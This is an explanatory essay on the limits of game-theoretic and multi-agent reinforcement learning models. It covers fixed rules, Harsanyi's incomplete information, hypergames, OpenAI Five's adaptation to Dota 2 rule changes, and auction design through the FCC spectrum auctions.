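# Why real problems rarely fit a game model: unfixed rules, open-ended actions and utilities that are hard to specify

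## What must be fixed before a game can be solved or learned?

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what several parties do. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern founded the field with a book in 1944, and in 1950 John Nash added the idea of equilibrium that most of the field now uses. Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward. Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) trains several such programs in one shared environment. It has a strong record in games that people play for sport. *Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) lists programs that beat professionals at poker, ranked above 99.8% of human players in the video game StarCraft II, and played the board game Stratego at expert level.

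Game solving and game learning both start from a game model, a formal description of a strategic situation. It specifies the players, the rules, the actions open to each player, and the utilities, which are numbers for how much each player values each outcome. The rules cover who moves when, what each player sees, and how combined actions lead to outcomes. Poker, StarCraft and Stratego come with a rulebook, and for poker all the parts of the model were settled long ago. Nobody has settled them for a wage dispute or a busy road junction, so an analyst who wants to use the mathematics must first write, estimate or build the model.

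### One small game

*If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?* (Shoham, Powers and Grenager, 2006) discusses a two-player game in which the row player picks Up or Down while the column player picks Left or Right. The first number in each cell is the row player's utility and the second is the column player's.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

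A strategy is a plan that gives a player's action, or probabilities over actions, in every situation. When each player moves only once, the simplest strategies are single actions. Down is better for the row player whatever the column player does, because it yields 2 rather than 1 against Left and 4 rather than 3 against Right. A column player who can work this out will choose Left, which yields 1 rather than 0 against Down. The pair (Down, Left) is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. It is the game's only Nash equilibrium, even though (Up, Right) would give both players more.

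That answer depends on every part of the model. Suppose the row player moves first and the column player sees the move. The column player will answer Up with Right and Down with Left, so the row player gets 3 from Up and only 2 from Down, and should switch to Up. Repeating the game can have the same effect because, as Shoham and colleagues point out, a row player who keeps choosing Up can teach an attentive opponent to reply with Right.

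If the players again move once, simultaneously, but the column player can also walk away for a payoff of 1.5, leaving the row player with 0 in either row, then the column player walks away in every equilibrium. If instead the rules and actions stay as they were, but the column player's payoff in the bottom left cell changes from 1 to −1, Right becomes the column player's better choice in both rows. The equilibrium then moves to (Down, Right), where the row player gets 4 and the column player gets 0.

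In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, utilities describe attitudes to risk as well as rankings of outcomes, so a row player with the numbers above must be indifferent between a certain 3 and a coin toss between 2 and 4. Even rankings alone leave plenty of room for error. Murphy (2025) reports in *Reinforcement Learning* that there are 78 structurally different two-by-two games in which both players strictly rank the four outcomes.

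### The same demands over many steps

Most real situations last longer than one move. The usual model in MARL is the Markov game, in which joint actions change a shared state, step after step, and give each player a reward. Yang and colleagues define it by six elements:

⟨N, S, {Aⁱ}, P, {Rⁱ}, γ⟩

At each step, all agents observe the state s and act simultaneously. Their joint action **a** moves the environment to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, **a**), and agent i receives the reward Rⁱ(s, **a**, s′). Each agent tries to maximise the expected sum of its rewards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ. The modeller must specify the agents, the states, the actions, P, every Rⁱ and γ.

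- N is the number of agents. Somebody has to decide who counts as a player, and most methods then hold the number constant.
- S is the set of states. A state must contain everything in the past that bears on the future, because P depends on nothing else.
- Aⁱ is agent i's action set, a complete list of its possible moves.
- P needs a probability for every next state, given every state and every joint action.
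- Rⁱ needs a number for every transition, separately for each agent.
- γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the future. At 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its face value; at 0.99, for about nine tenths.

If the agents see only part of the state, the modeller must also specify what each one observes, and with what errors.

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) uses a running example in which robots collect apples on a grid. Each robot and each apple has a level, and robots standing next to an apple can take it if their levels add up to at least the apple's. A robot can move in four directions, collect or do nothing, so three robots have 6³ = 216 joint actions. On an eight-by-eight grid, three robots that may share a square have 262,144 arrangements, so P must cover about 57 million combinations of arrangement and joint action,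 not counting the apples. A short program can generate them all because the example's designers also made up its physics, but nobody can write an equivalent program for a junction full of human drivers with the same confidence.

### What a solver needs and what a learner needs

A solver takes the model as its input. Dynamic programming, the classical method for problems with many steps, needs the exact transition and reward functions. Game theorists commonly also assume that the players know the whole model, often as common knowledge (everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on).

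A learning agent gets by on much less. Q-learning, one of the basic algorithms, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that follows from taking action a in state s. After each step it corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and α sets the size of the correction. The formula doesn't contain P, and the agent needs only the single number r, not the reward function. Murphy distinguishes game theory from MARL on this point, since game theorists usually assume that the rules and payoffs are known, while MARL researchers assume that agents must learn them by interacting. Rawat (2026) writes in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that the practical benefit comes in domains where building a simulator is easier than specifying a model, such as board games and robot physics.

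So learning removes a large assumption, but people still supply other parts of the update rule. In most training, someone has written the simulator that produces s′, the function inside it that computes the reward r, the list of actions the maximum runs over, and the value of γ. Albrecht and colleagues write that in most applications of interest, nobody can obtain accurate and complete specifications, and the best available substitute is often a simulator that produces samples of next states and rewards. Their formal definition requires only that the simulator's probabilities be approximately right. An agent that trains entirely inside the simulator cannot find out how good the approximation is.

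Reinforcement learning researchers have traditionally controlled the process that generates their data and been able to run it millions of times, a position Rawat calls "simulator omnipotence." Economists mostly work with records of choices that other people made for their own reasons. In Rawat's simulations, exact dynamic programming generally matched or beat learning from samples when a full model was available and small enough to solve.

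The robots and apples show how much a line of code can decide. In one version every robot receives +1 whenever any robot collects an apple, which makes them a team. In the version that Albrecht and colleagues actually use, only the robots that took part receive a reward. Those robots have a reason to race each other to the light apples while still needing each other for the heavy ones. The two versions have the same grid and the same six actions, but they are different games, and an agent in either one receives only a stream of numbers. (Choosing rewards for several learners at once is a hard problem in its own right.)

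A reward function is a signal that a programmer chose, and it may poorly represent what anybody values, even though textbooks treat "reward" and "utility" as two fields' words for the same quantity. The usual justification is von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, by which any agent with sufficiently consistent preferences acts as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. The theorem establishes that this function exists but doesn't specify it, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that real decision-makers can violate the theorem's conditions.

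### A practitioner's complaint

Data scientists in industry face the same difficulty when they try to use these methods. Griffin (2020), a staff data scientist at Cisco, argued in the survey *The Big Three* that companies use data mostly to find out what is happening, and neglect why it is happening and what to do about it. Game theory and reinforcement learning address the question of what to do. Griffin divided the barriers to using game theory into computational complexity and modelling. On modelling, Griffin objected that the methods typically need fixed rules, fixed actions and a complicated utility function, whereas "Real world problems rarely have a fixed set of rules and actions", and their utilities are hard to specify.

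Griffin is one practitioner and gave no figures to support "rarely". Game theorists had also recognised part of the problem decades earlier. In 1967, John Harsanyi was writing about games of incomplete information, in which players lack some of the facts that define the game. Still, the survey's own business example supports the complaint. A company wants to stop customers from dropping their service contracts, and may send a basic email, an email about product usage, or both. This list is a convenience that leaves out other possible actions, such as a telephone call. The company must also assign a utility to losing a customer. The example has only one decision-maker, and an analyst who wanted to treat the customer as a second player would need the customer's actions and utilities as well.

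However, "fixed" can mean more than one thing. Q-learning needs a fixed list of actions, but it can work without being given the rules in advance. Parts of a model can be missing in different ways, and learning helps much more with some than with others.

Part of a game may exist but be unknown to a player. A used-car seller, for example, usually has a lowest acceptable price in mind that the buyer doesn't know. The remedy is more information. The buyer can ask, look up what similar cars sold for, or assign probabilities to the possible prices and revise them during the haggling. Learning by trial and error also helps, since each trial reveals a little more about something that already exists.

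The rules may change. A commuter who has found the fastest route to work loses that knowledge when the city turns a street one-way. The old observations were accurate, but more of them would not help. The commuter has to notice the change and learn again, or choose a route that is tolerable under several street plans. In MARL, the environment can seem to shift even though P stays the same, because the probability of the next state, from one agent's point of view, depends on what the other agents do, and they are still learning.

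In some problems, nobody has ever defined the actions or the utilities. Suppose three siblings are dividing their late mother's belongings. No list of the possible arrangements exists (they could sell the piano, share it by the year, or trade it for the photographs), and none of them has ever considered how many years of caring for her the piano is worth. They can't find that number by collecting data, because it doesn't exist. They have to make one up or agree on a procedure that doesn't need one. Learning algorithms can't help at this point, because whoever builds the environment must define the actions and the reward before training can start.

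It can be hard to tell why a negotiator gives different answers to the same question on Monday and Thursday. The negotiator may have a settled preference but express it badly, may have changed their mind, or may have had no view until asked. An analyst who assumes the first will average the two answers, which makes little sense in the other two cases.

### A wrong model does different damage to different users

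How much a faulty model matters depends on its purpose. Shoham and colleagues found five distinct aims in research on learning among several agents, and complained that researchers often left their aims unstated and mixed them up. Four of the aims are to compute solutions, to describe behaviour, to advise an agent on a team, and to advise an agent among rivals. The fifth, which they call "normative", is to determine which learning rules are in equilibrium with one another, and is rather specialised.

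Solving a game does not reveal errors in the model. The algorithm still converges, and its result is a correct Nash equilibrium of the game as written. If the column player's payoff in the bottom left cell should have been −1, the calculation that yields (Down, Left) will not show the mistake, and the harm will come later, when somebody applies the result.

Someone describing how people or animals learn can test their predictions against behavior, which the first user cannot do. Shoham and colleagues want such models to agree with how people behave, typically in laboratory experiments. The test is imperfect because when a prediction fails, either the assumed learning rule or the assumed payoffs may be wrong, and a researcher can often rescue one by adjusting the other.

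Mistakes in advice do the most harm, because somebody acts on it against opponents who may not behave as the model assumes. Advice can go wrong even when the rules, actions and payoffs are all correct. In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is to choose each throw with probability one third. This strategy breaks even on average against any opponent, but a tournament rewards exploiting weak players. Shoham and colleagues describe a championship in Toronto in October 2005 with 495 entrants, and remark that players of the equilibrium strategy never win such events. The rules fixed the action set by disqualifying anyone who threw Dynamite, Bird, Well or Spock. The winner, a local lawyer, claimed to read opponents' minds. Shoham and colleagues admit that the example is partly humorous, and they expect that two people who played each other for long enough would drift towards the equilibrium.

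One cautious approach is to require a guaranteed payoff. Shoham and colleagues require, among other things, that a learning algorithm facing an opponent outside the class it was designed for earn almost as much as the player could secure against the worst possible play. In the small game above, the row player can secure 2 by choosing Down. Calculating this guarantee requires a complete list of the column player's possible actions, but no theory of how the column player thinks. If the column player can also walk away, the row player can secure at most 0.

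## What happens when the rules are unknown, disputed or changing?

When two firms compete on price, neither usually knows the other's costs. Firm 1's best price depends on those costs, because a low-cost rival can afford to undercut. It also depends on what firm 2 believes about firm 1's costs, on what firm 2 thinks firm 1 believes about firm 2's costs, and so on without end. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, blamed this infinite regress for the slow progress of the theory of incomplete information, and introduced the approach to avoiding it that is still standard.

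### Turning ignorance into a lottery

Harsanyi replaced the uncertain game with a larger one that every player knows. The analyst lists whatever the others may not know about a player, such as costs, cash reserves and information about rivals. Each possible combination of these facts is a type. The analyst then chooses a single probability distribution over the players' types and assumes that all the players know it. The larger game opens with a lottery that draws a type for each player. Players see only their own type, use it to work out how likely the others' types are, and choose an action. A strategy specifies an action for every type the player might be.

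Suppose that each firm has either low or high costs, with these probabilities:

| | Firm 2 low | Firm 2 high |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 low | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Firm 1 high | 0.1 | 0.4 |

If firm 1 has low costs, it believes firm 2 also has low costs with probability 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8. If firm 1 has high costs, that probability is 0.2. Firm 2 reasons in the same way, and the table also determines what each firm thinks the other believes. A low-cost firm 1 is 80% sure that firm 2 puts the chance of a low-cost firm 1 at 0.8, because a low-cost firm 2 would hold that belief. Every further layer of belief can be calculated from the same four numbers, which removes the regress.

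The firms still don't know each other's costs, but they are now like poker players, who can't see each other's hands but know which cards are in the deck. Game theorists call this imperfect rather than incomplete information, and they already had methods for analyzing it. A Nash equilibrium of the larger game is a Bayesian equilibrium of the original one.

A player's best choice can depend on the probabilities. Suppose a buyer values a used car at $7,000 and can make one final offer to a seller whose lowest acceptable price is either $4,000 or $6,000. An offer of $6,000 leaves the buyer $1,000 better off for certain. An offer of $4,000 leaves the buyer $3,000 better off, but only if the seller would accept it. The lower offer is therefore better on average if the probability of acceptance is above one third.

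### What the lottery takes for granted

An analyst needs a complete list of the possible games to model uncertainty about the rules. Harsanyi allowed for players who don't know which moves an opponent has. The analyst can treat an unavailable move as an available one with a payoff so low that nobody would choose it. For example, an army that doesn't know how many guns the enemy has can still imagine the enemy firing any number of them. But the method fails for a move that nobody has thought of, because nobody can give it a payoff.

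Learning from experience doesn't solve this problem either, because no amount of evidence can raise a probability that starts at zero, as Johanson, Hughes and colleagues (2022) point out in *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They use the statistician L. J. Savage's distinction between small worlds, where you can always plan ahead, and large worlds, where you must sometimes wait to deal with a problem until it arises. They write that Bayesian decision theory is valid only in small worlds and that the real world is a large one.

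Harsanyi's construction also assumes a common prior, meaning that everyone's beliefs come from the same initial distribution. Suppose firm 1 keeps the beliefs above, but firm 2 thinks the two firms' costs are unrelated and always puts the chance of a low-cost rival at 0.5. No table can produce both sets of beliefs, because firm 2's beliefs require the two numbers in each column to be equal, which makes the rows identical, while firm 1's beliefs require the rows to differ.

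In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by 'Bayesian' Players, Part III*, Harsanyi (1968) distinguished consistent games, which have a common prior distribution, from inconsistent ones, which don't. Reinhard Selten suggested a variant that can handle both by treating each type of a player as a separate player. The mathematics therefore doesn't require a common prior, but the analyst must still specify the beliefs of every type.

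Most economists have kept the assumption anyway. Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why they let people have their own utilities but not their own probabilities, when Savage's theory derives both separately for each decision-maker. One defence is that people who have always received the same information ought to hold the same beliefs. Another is convenience. Chalkiadakis, Akasiadis and colleagues (2025), in *Graph Neural Networks, Deep Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Topic Modeling*, reply that prior information is not common in most real environments, and find it highly improbable that everyone once shared the same beliefs, including beliefs about each other's beliefs. They also concede that the critics have argued mostly from philosophy and theory, and that nobody has yet made a convincing practical replacement. (The economist Robert Wilson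 made a related complaint about how much common knowledge the theory of auctions assumes.)

The assumption seems to me more reasonable for used cars, where both sides can look up thousands of recorded sales, than for a dispute with no precedent.

### When almost everyone knows

Players can share a prior and still fail to coordinate if they fall slightly short of common knowledge. Rubinstein's *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989) shows this with an example involving two possible situations, a and b. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, in *Rubinstein's Proof*, gives them probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49.

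Each player chooses A or B. Both earn 1 if they both choose the action that fits the situation, and 0 if both choose the wrong one. If their choices differ, the one who chose B loses 2 and the other gets 0.

Only Lizzi learns which situation they are in. In situation b, Lizzi's computer automatically sends a message to Joanna's, which automatically confirms it. Lizzi's computer then confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost, which ends the exchange. Each player then sees how many messages her own computer sent, and chooses.

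- **Lizzi's computer sent none.** The situation is a. Here A pays 1 or 0, while B pays 0 or −2, so Lizzi chooses A.
- **Joanna's computer sent none.** Either the situation is a (probability 0.51), or it is b and the first message got lost (0.49 × 0.01 = 0.0049). Joanna is 99% sure of a, and chooses A.
- **Lizzi's computer sent one.** Lizzi knows that the situation is b, but has no confirmation. Either the message got lost (0.01) or the reply did (0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099). There is a 50.25% chance that Joanna heard nothing and will choose A. Even if Joanna would choose B in the other case, B gives Lizzi an average of 0.4975 × 1 − 0.5025 × 2, or about −0.51. A gives 0, so Lizzi chooses A.
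- **Joanna's computer sent one.** The same sum applies. It is slightly more likely than not that Lizzi got no confirmation and will choose A, so Joanna does too.

The same argument applies for any number of messages. After 40 messages each, both players know that the situation is b, both know that the other knows, and so on for dozens of levels, yet both still choose A and get nothing. If b were common knowledge, they could both choose B in equilibrium and earn 1.

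They lose a lot by this. Suppose Lizzi always chose B in situation b, and Joanna chose B after receiving any message. On average Lizzi would earn about 0.985 and Joanna 0.995, compared with 0.51 each in the equilibrium. But Lizzi would want to abandon this plan whenever no confirmation came, and the same reasoning would apply again.

Real people with 40 on the screen would probably coordinate on B, and Rubinstein himself calls the example paradoxical in his abstract. The argument for A takes more steps than people normally follow. *A Survey on Hypergame Theory* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025) cites evidence that human strategic reasoning seldom goes beyond three levels, and somebody who stops there has no argument against B after 40 messages. The argument also depends on the payoffs. If the penalty for choosing B alone were 0.5 instead of 2, the third step above would fail, because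 Lizzi could gain from B if Joanna was willing to choose it.

The result does not depend on the messages being automatic, however. *Faulty Communication* shows that it holds with more realistic timing, and in groups of more than two who meet publicly but never all together. It may also hold when players can decide whether to communicate. I would therefore base the objection mainly on how far people reason. That objection is less reassuring for anyone who uses software to compute exact equilibria, since an exact solution includes every step of the reasoning.

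### Each side in its own game

In Harsanyi's model, players know what they are uncertain about, but people can also be wrong about the rules without suspecting it. In 1977 P. G. Bennett introduced the hypergame, a model that contains a separate game for each player, the one that player believes is being played. *Hypergame Theory* (Kovach, Gibson and Lamont, 2015) describes how players may be mistaken about the others' preferences, the actions available to them, or who is playing.

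Trencsenyi and colleagues illustrate the idea with a game of rock-paper-scissors in which one player doesn't recognise Scissors as a possible move. With the usual scoring, this player should choose Paper, which beats Rock and draws with itself. An opponent who doesn't know this and picks each of the three moves with equal probability will break even on average. An opponent who does know can win every round by playing Scissors, until the first player realises that the move is allowed.

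The literature distinguishes these cases by level. In a first-level hypergame the players see different games and nobody realises it, while in a second-level hypergame at least one player does. A third level adds beliefs about what others believe about the games being played, which requires writing eight separate games even with only two players.

A hypergame can also explain why an opponent looks irrational. In the small game where (Down, Left) was the only equilibrium, the row player might wrongly believe that the column player gets −1 in that cell. The row player would then expect Right and see Left as a blunder, even though Left is the correct choice given the column player's actual payoffs.

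The standard historical example is the fall of France in 1940, which Bennett and Malcolm Dando analysed in 1979. French planners expected Germany to attack either at the Maginot Line or through Belgium, and had an answer to both. Their plan was sound for the game they thought they were playing, but they had dismissed a third option, an attack through the Ardennes, as infeasible. *Aristotle's fallacy* (Giesen and Bennett, 1979) applied the same approach to decisions in the oil shipping business.

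Hypergames usually need only a ranking of outcomes, which avoids some of the difficulty of assigning them numbers. But the analyst has to write several games instead of one, including games that exist only in one player's mind, and this is much easier with hindsight. An analyst who knows the outcome and is free to choose what each side believed can make almost any decision look rational, so a good fit to a past conflict is weak evidence that the model would have predicted the outcome.

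Bennett's method began as a tool for analysing conflicts after the event. Trencsenyi and colleagues reviewed 49 studies compatible with software agents and found that practical applications often simplified the theory, and that the field lacked a formal language for writing down hypergames.

Players can sometimes correct their misperceptions of a game by playing it repeatedly. Kovach and colleagues describe a method called swap learning, in which a player who sees an unexpected move revises their belief about how the opponent ranks the outcomes. This reduces the misperception but can leave the player with inconsistent beliefs. A modified version avoids the inconsistency, but it relies on the strong assumption that the opponent knows the true game and plays it as well as possible.

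### Rules that don't stay put

So far the rules have been fixed, even if the players didn't know them. When the rules change, mathematical guarantees for a fixed game may no longer hold, and which ones fail depends on what has changed.

Q-learning's estimates provably approach the correct values if the transition probabilities and rewards stay the same, the agent keeps trying every action in every state, and the step size α shrinks at a suitable rate. But a shrinking α makes the agent slow to adapt when the rules change. Suppose an action with no later consequences gives a reward of 1 for 1,000 trials, and then a rule change cuts the reward to 0. If α is 1/n on the nth trial, the estimate is the average of all rewards so far, so it is still 0.5 after another 1,000 trials. With α fixed at 0.1, the estimate drops below 0.1 after 22 trials. But if the rewards are random, a fixed α keeps the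 estimate fluctuating indefinitely, so the agent gives up convergence to be able to adapt.

Other learning agents cause a similar problem even under fixed rules. Chalkiadakis and colleagues add that the Markov assumption about states may fail, and they don't regard convergence to an equilibrium as a necessary property of real multi-agent systems. Johanson and colleagues see an advantage in the instability because it gives agents a continuing reason to try new behaviour. But they write that in practice such systems often settle into an equilibrium and stop exploring.

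A Markov game has a fixed number of agents, but firefighting robots leave to refill their tanks, and some may never return. Adam Eck, Leen-Kiat Soh and Prashant Doshi study such settings, which they call open agent systems. If each robot has six actions and a fourth robot joins three others, the number of joint actions rises from 216 to 1,296, and an equilibrium for three robots need not be one for four. A modeller can include the absent robots from the start and give each of them a state meaning "away", but must know the largest possible number of robots and what kinds might turn up.

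A newcomer can cause trouble even if the number of players stays the same. Two robots that train together in a corridor may learn to pass on the left, while another pair may learn to pass on the right. Both conventions are equilibria, but a guarantee that each pair will reach an equilibrium doesn't help when a robot from one pair meets a robot from the other.

Chalkiadakis and colleagues recommend graph neural networks, which represent agents as nodes and their interactions as links. Such a network can use the same learned weights at every node, so it can include another agent without new weights. But the existing agents still need a way to predict how the newcomer will behave, and as of 2025 Chalkiadakis and colleagues knew of no work that had used these networks to model complicated or uncertain strategic interactions.

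Players sometimes try to change the rules, as when companies lobby or residents petition to have their street made one-way. A Nash equilibrium guarantees only that no player gains by changing strategy alone under the current rules. In the small game, a rule that made the row player move first would leave both players better off by 1. Each would give up as much as 1 in payoff to get this rule, so the old equilibrium is unlikely to last if they can adopt it. An analyst can add rule changes to the list of moves, but must then specify which changes are possible and how the players adopt them, and those rules may also be disputed.

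### How OpenAI Five kept up with a changing game

OpenAI had to deal with changing rules when it trained OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2, between June 2018 and April 2019. In the game, two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. The rules take up hundreds of thousands of lines of code, and Valve, the game's publisher, revises them from time to time. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the program had to play the latest version to be comparable with humans. OpenAI moved it to one of the new versions eight days before it beat the world champions.

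In addition to Valve's changes, the engineers kept altering the network and gradually added parts of the game that they had left out at first. Training from scratch after each change would have been safe but too slow and expensive, so they developed a set of techniques, which they called surgery, to carry a trained network over into a changed environment without losing its skill.

The simplest case is a new input, such as a timer showing when a certain item will appear. A layer of the network computes y = Wx from its inputs x, so the engineers added columns of zeros to the weights W for the new inputs. The timer had no effect at first, and the enlarged network played exactly as before. Training then moved the new weights away from zero if the information was useful. Enlarging the network's memory from 2,048 to 4,096 units was harder, because new units that all started at zero would have stayed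 identical. The engineers gave them small random weights instead, as large as possible without noticeably hurting play.

No such trick can preserve behaviour exactly when the rules change. For some new versions of Dota 2, the engineers switched over all at once, and the old policy played well enough to adapt. Where possible, they phased changes in, gradually increasing the share of training games that included the change from none to all. They had learned to do this from buyback, an action that a hand-written script had controlled. When they gave the network control of it all at once, the network misused it, and then began to adapt its whole strategy to games in which everyone misused it. With gradual phasing, they could go back and try again more slowly if skill began to fall.

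Berner and colleagues report performing roughly one surgery every two weeks, and more than twenty in total. Only three of the fifteen entries in their dated list of successful surgeries and major environment changes are new versions of Dota 2, so most of the work came from the team's own changes to the system.

To measure how much time and computation surgery had saved, Berner and colleagues trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch on the final version of the setup. This took two months and about 150 petaflop/s-days of computation (one petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day). OpenAI Five had used about 770 by the time it beat the champions. Twenty restarts, each as long as Rerun, would have taken 40 months instead of 10 and, by the same arithmetic, about 3,000 petaflop/s-days. Berner and colleagues call this comparison naive, because without surgery they would probably have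 made fewer changes.

With surgery, however, OpenAI Five levelled off below the skill that a model trained from scratch could reach. Rerun, which was trained from scratch, went on to win over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five.

This is good evidence that a trained system can handle rule changes when engineers know about them in advance, can rewrite the inputs and actions by hand, and can run the new rules in a simulator on tens of thousands of processors. It shows little about how an agent would handle a change it had to notice by itself. The program also played with only 17 of the game's 117 characters.

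OpenAI Five coped much better with unfamiliar opponents. After the championship match, OpenAI let the public play against it for four days, and it won 99.4% of 7,257 games against 3,193 teams. Those wins include 3,140 games that people abandoned, but only 29 teams beat it. All five of its players were copies of one network, so these games didn't test whether it could work with unfamiliar teammates. Six years later, Chalkiadakis and colleagues still listed changing environments and the balance between stability and adaptation among the open challenges for learning in strategic settings.

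## Can the rules be fixed by designing the institution?

OpenAI had no say in how Valve changed Dota 2. But a government that sells drilling rights, or a city that assigns children to schools, can write the rules itself, publish them and turn away anyone who won't follow them. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to write such rules. A mechanism specifies which messages each participant may send, such as a bid or a ranking of schools, and how those messages determine who gets what and who pays. An analyst can then read the rules instead of guessing them, but still can't see what the participants want or what they believe about each other.

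### Wilson's critique

In 1987 the economist Robert Wilson described game theory as strong at working out the consequences of trading rules that really are common knowledge, but weak where it assumed that other things are common knowledge too, such as one bidder's probabilities for another bidder's preferences. "Only by repeated weakening of common knowledge assumptions will the theory approximate reality," Wilson wrote, in a passage that Bergemann and Morris (2012) take as the starting point for *An Introduction into Robust Mechanism Design*.

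An extreme example shows what can go wrong. Suppose two bidders each value a painting at either $100 or $50, and each thinks it 80% likely that the other has the same value. The seller requires anyone who claims the low value to accept a bet that pays them $100 if the rival also claims the low value and costs them $400 if the rival claims the high one. A low-value bidder breaks even on average, since 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 400 = 0. A high-value bidder who claims the low value loses $300 on average, far more than a lower price could save them. So nobody gains by lying, and the seller can charge the winner the full amount the painting is worth to them.

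Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean proved a general version of this result in 1988, but no auction house works this way. If low-value bidders think the chance of a match is 70% rather than 80%, they expect to lose $50 on the bet, so they don't take part. Zvika Neeman showed that the scheme also fails when a bidder's beliefs don't reveal that bidder's value.

Bergemann and Morris write that mechanisms that are optimal in theory are often too complicated for practitioners, who choose simpler and apparently inferior ones. In 2000, Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin wanted what they called "detail-free" auction rules, which don't depend on the probabilities or formulas of one application and work in a broad range of circumstances.

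### An auction that needs no beliefs

The second-price auction comes close to this ideal. Each bidder submits one sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo value an item at $100, $80 and $60, and bid those amounts. Ana wins, pays $80 and is $20 better off.

The table shows Ana's gain from three possible bids, depending on the highest bid among Ana's rivals.

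| Ana's bid | Highest rival bid is $80 | Highest rival bid is $110 |
|---|---|---|
| $75 | 0 | 0 |
| $100 | 20 | 0 |
| $120 | 20 | −10 |

Ana's bid determines whether she wins, but not the price she pays, which is the highest rival bid. She wants to win exactly when that bid is below $100. Bidding $100 achieves this in every case, so she doesn't need to know how many rivals there are, what they want or whether they are rational.

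In a first-price auction, where the winner pays their own bid, Ana has to bid below $100 to gain anything, and how far below depends on her rivals. If each rival's value is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $120, and everyone knows this, then in equilibrium Ana bids two thirds of her value, about $67, against two rivals and half of it, $50, against one.

The simplicity has several drawbacks. Under the assumptions just given, the two formats raise the same revenue on average, but a seller can usually earn more by adding a reserve price, below which the item stays unsold. The best reserve is $60 if values range up to $120, and $100 if they range up to $200, so the seller needs beliefs about the range of values even though the bidders don't. Bergemann and Morris report that if bidders also receive noisy private hints about each other's values, the two formats no longer raise equal revenue,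 and neither is better in general.

The format also makes collusion easy. If Ana pays Ben to stay out, the price drops from $80 to $60. Ben can't profit from breaking the deal, because he would have to outbid Ana's $100 for something he values at $80. In a first-price auction, Ana would have to lower her own bid to benefit, and Ben could then cheat by bidding slightly more. A dishonest seller can also exploit the second-price format by inventing a $95 bid after opening Ana's envelope.

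Finally, Ana must know what the item is worth to her. Companies that bid for an oil field all want the same oil, but each can only estimate how much there is. The company with the highest estimate tends to win, and has probably overestimated. Wilson advised oil companies on this "winner's curse". In *Robert Wilson On Economic Engineering, Game Theory, & Auction Design* (Singh, 2025), he says they corrected their bidding within a few years of understanding it.

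Bergemann and Morris wanted to derive simple rules like these instead of just preferring them. They make the common knowledge assumptions explicit, then weaken them by letting Harsanyi's types hold a much wider range of beliefs. One of their main results, from 2005, is that for a broad class of problems, a mechanism that works whatever the participants believe about each other must make honesty each participant's best choice even after learning everyone else's information, as long as the others are honest. When all bidders know their own values, this becomes the property that Ana relied on, that honesty is best whatever the others do.

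That requirement can be too demanding. Philippe Jehiel and colleagues showed in 2006 that when each person has several separate pieces of information that affect other people's values, the only rules that satisfy it are typically those that ignore this information. The theory also relaxes only assumptions about beliefs, so the designer still has to know the possible outcomes and the general form of the utilities.

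Some goals can't be achieved even in simple cases. Take the used-car buyer who would pay up to $7,000, and suppose the seller would accept $6,000. A broker could make honesty the best strategy for both by charging the buyer the seller's stated minimum and paying the seller the buyer's stated maximum. But the broker would then collect $6,000 and pay out $7,000. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when each side is unsure of the other's value and either value could be higher, no voluntary mechanism can bring about every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) follows trading rules from floor traders to AI agents and concludes that new technology has changed the cost of such impossibility results without removing them.

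### Selling the airwaves

In 1993 the US Congress authorised the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to auction licences to use radio frequencies. The FCC had many licences to sell, and the value of one often depended on who won another.

Suppose a company values the licences for Northern and Southern California at $100 million as a pair, but at $20 million each on their own. It has the highest bid on the northern licence, at $45 million, when a rival pushes the price of the southern one to $60 million. If the company stops bidding, it pays $45 million for something worth $20 million. If it buys the southern licence too, it pays $105 million in total and loses $5 million. Economists call this the exposure problem, and Wilson told Singh that firms are extremely sensitive to it.

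The second-price rule can be extended to several items by making each winner pay the amount by which their presence reduces the value that the other bidders obtain. Lawrence Ausubel and Paul Milgrom have shown that this can produce very bad results. Suppose one bidder would pay $100 million for a pair of licences but nothing for just one, while two others each value a single licence at $100 million. The two single-licence bidders win. If either had stayed away, the remaining bidders would still have obtained $100 million of value. Each winner therefore pays nothing, and the government gives away licences worth $200 million.

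The FCC instead adopted a simultaneous multiple-round auction, based largely on a proposal by Milgrom and Wilson. Under the rules, as Wilson described them to Singh, all the licences went on sale at once, with one round in the morning and another in the afternoon. After each round the FCC announced the highest bid on every licence, and a new bid had to be at least 5% higher. Bidding stayed open on every licence until nobody made a new bid on any of them, so that a company assembling a package could see all the prices and switch to other licences.

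This closing rule gave bidders a reason to hide their intentions until late. Milgrom's activity rule countered that incentive. Each company started with an entitlement to bid on a certain amount of spectrum, weighted by the population it served. The company had to bid on at least a third of its entitlement in the first phase, two thirds in the second and all of it at the end, or lose the unused part.

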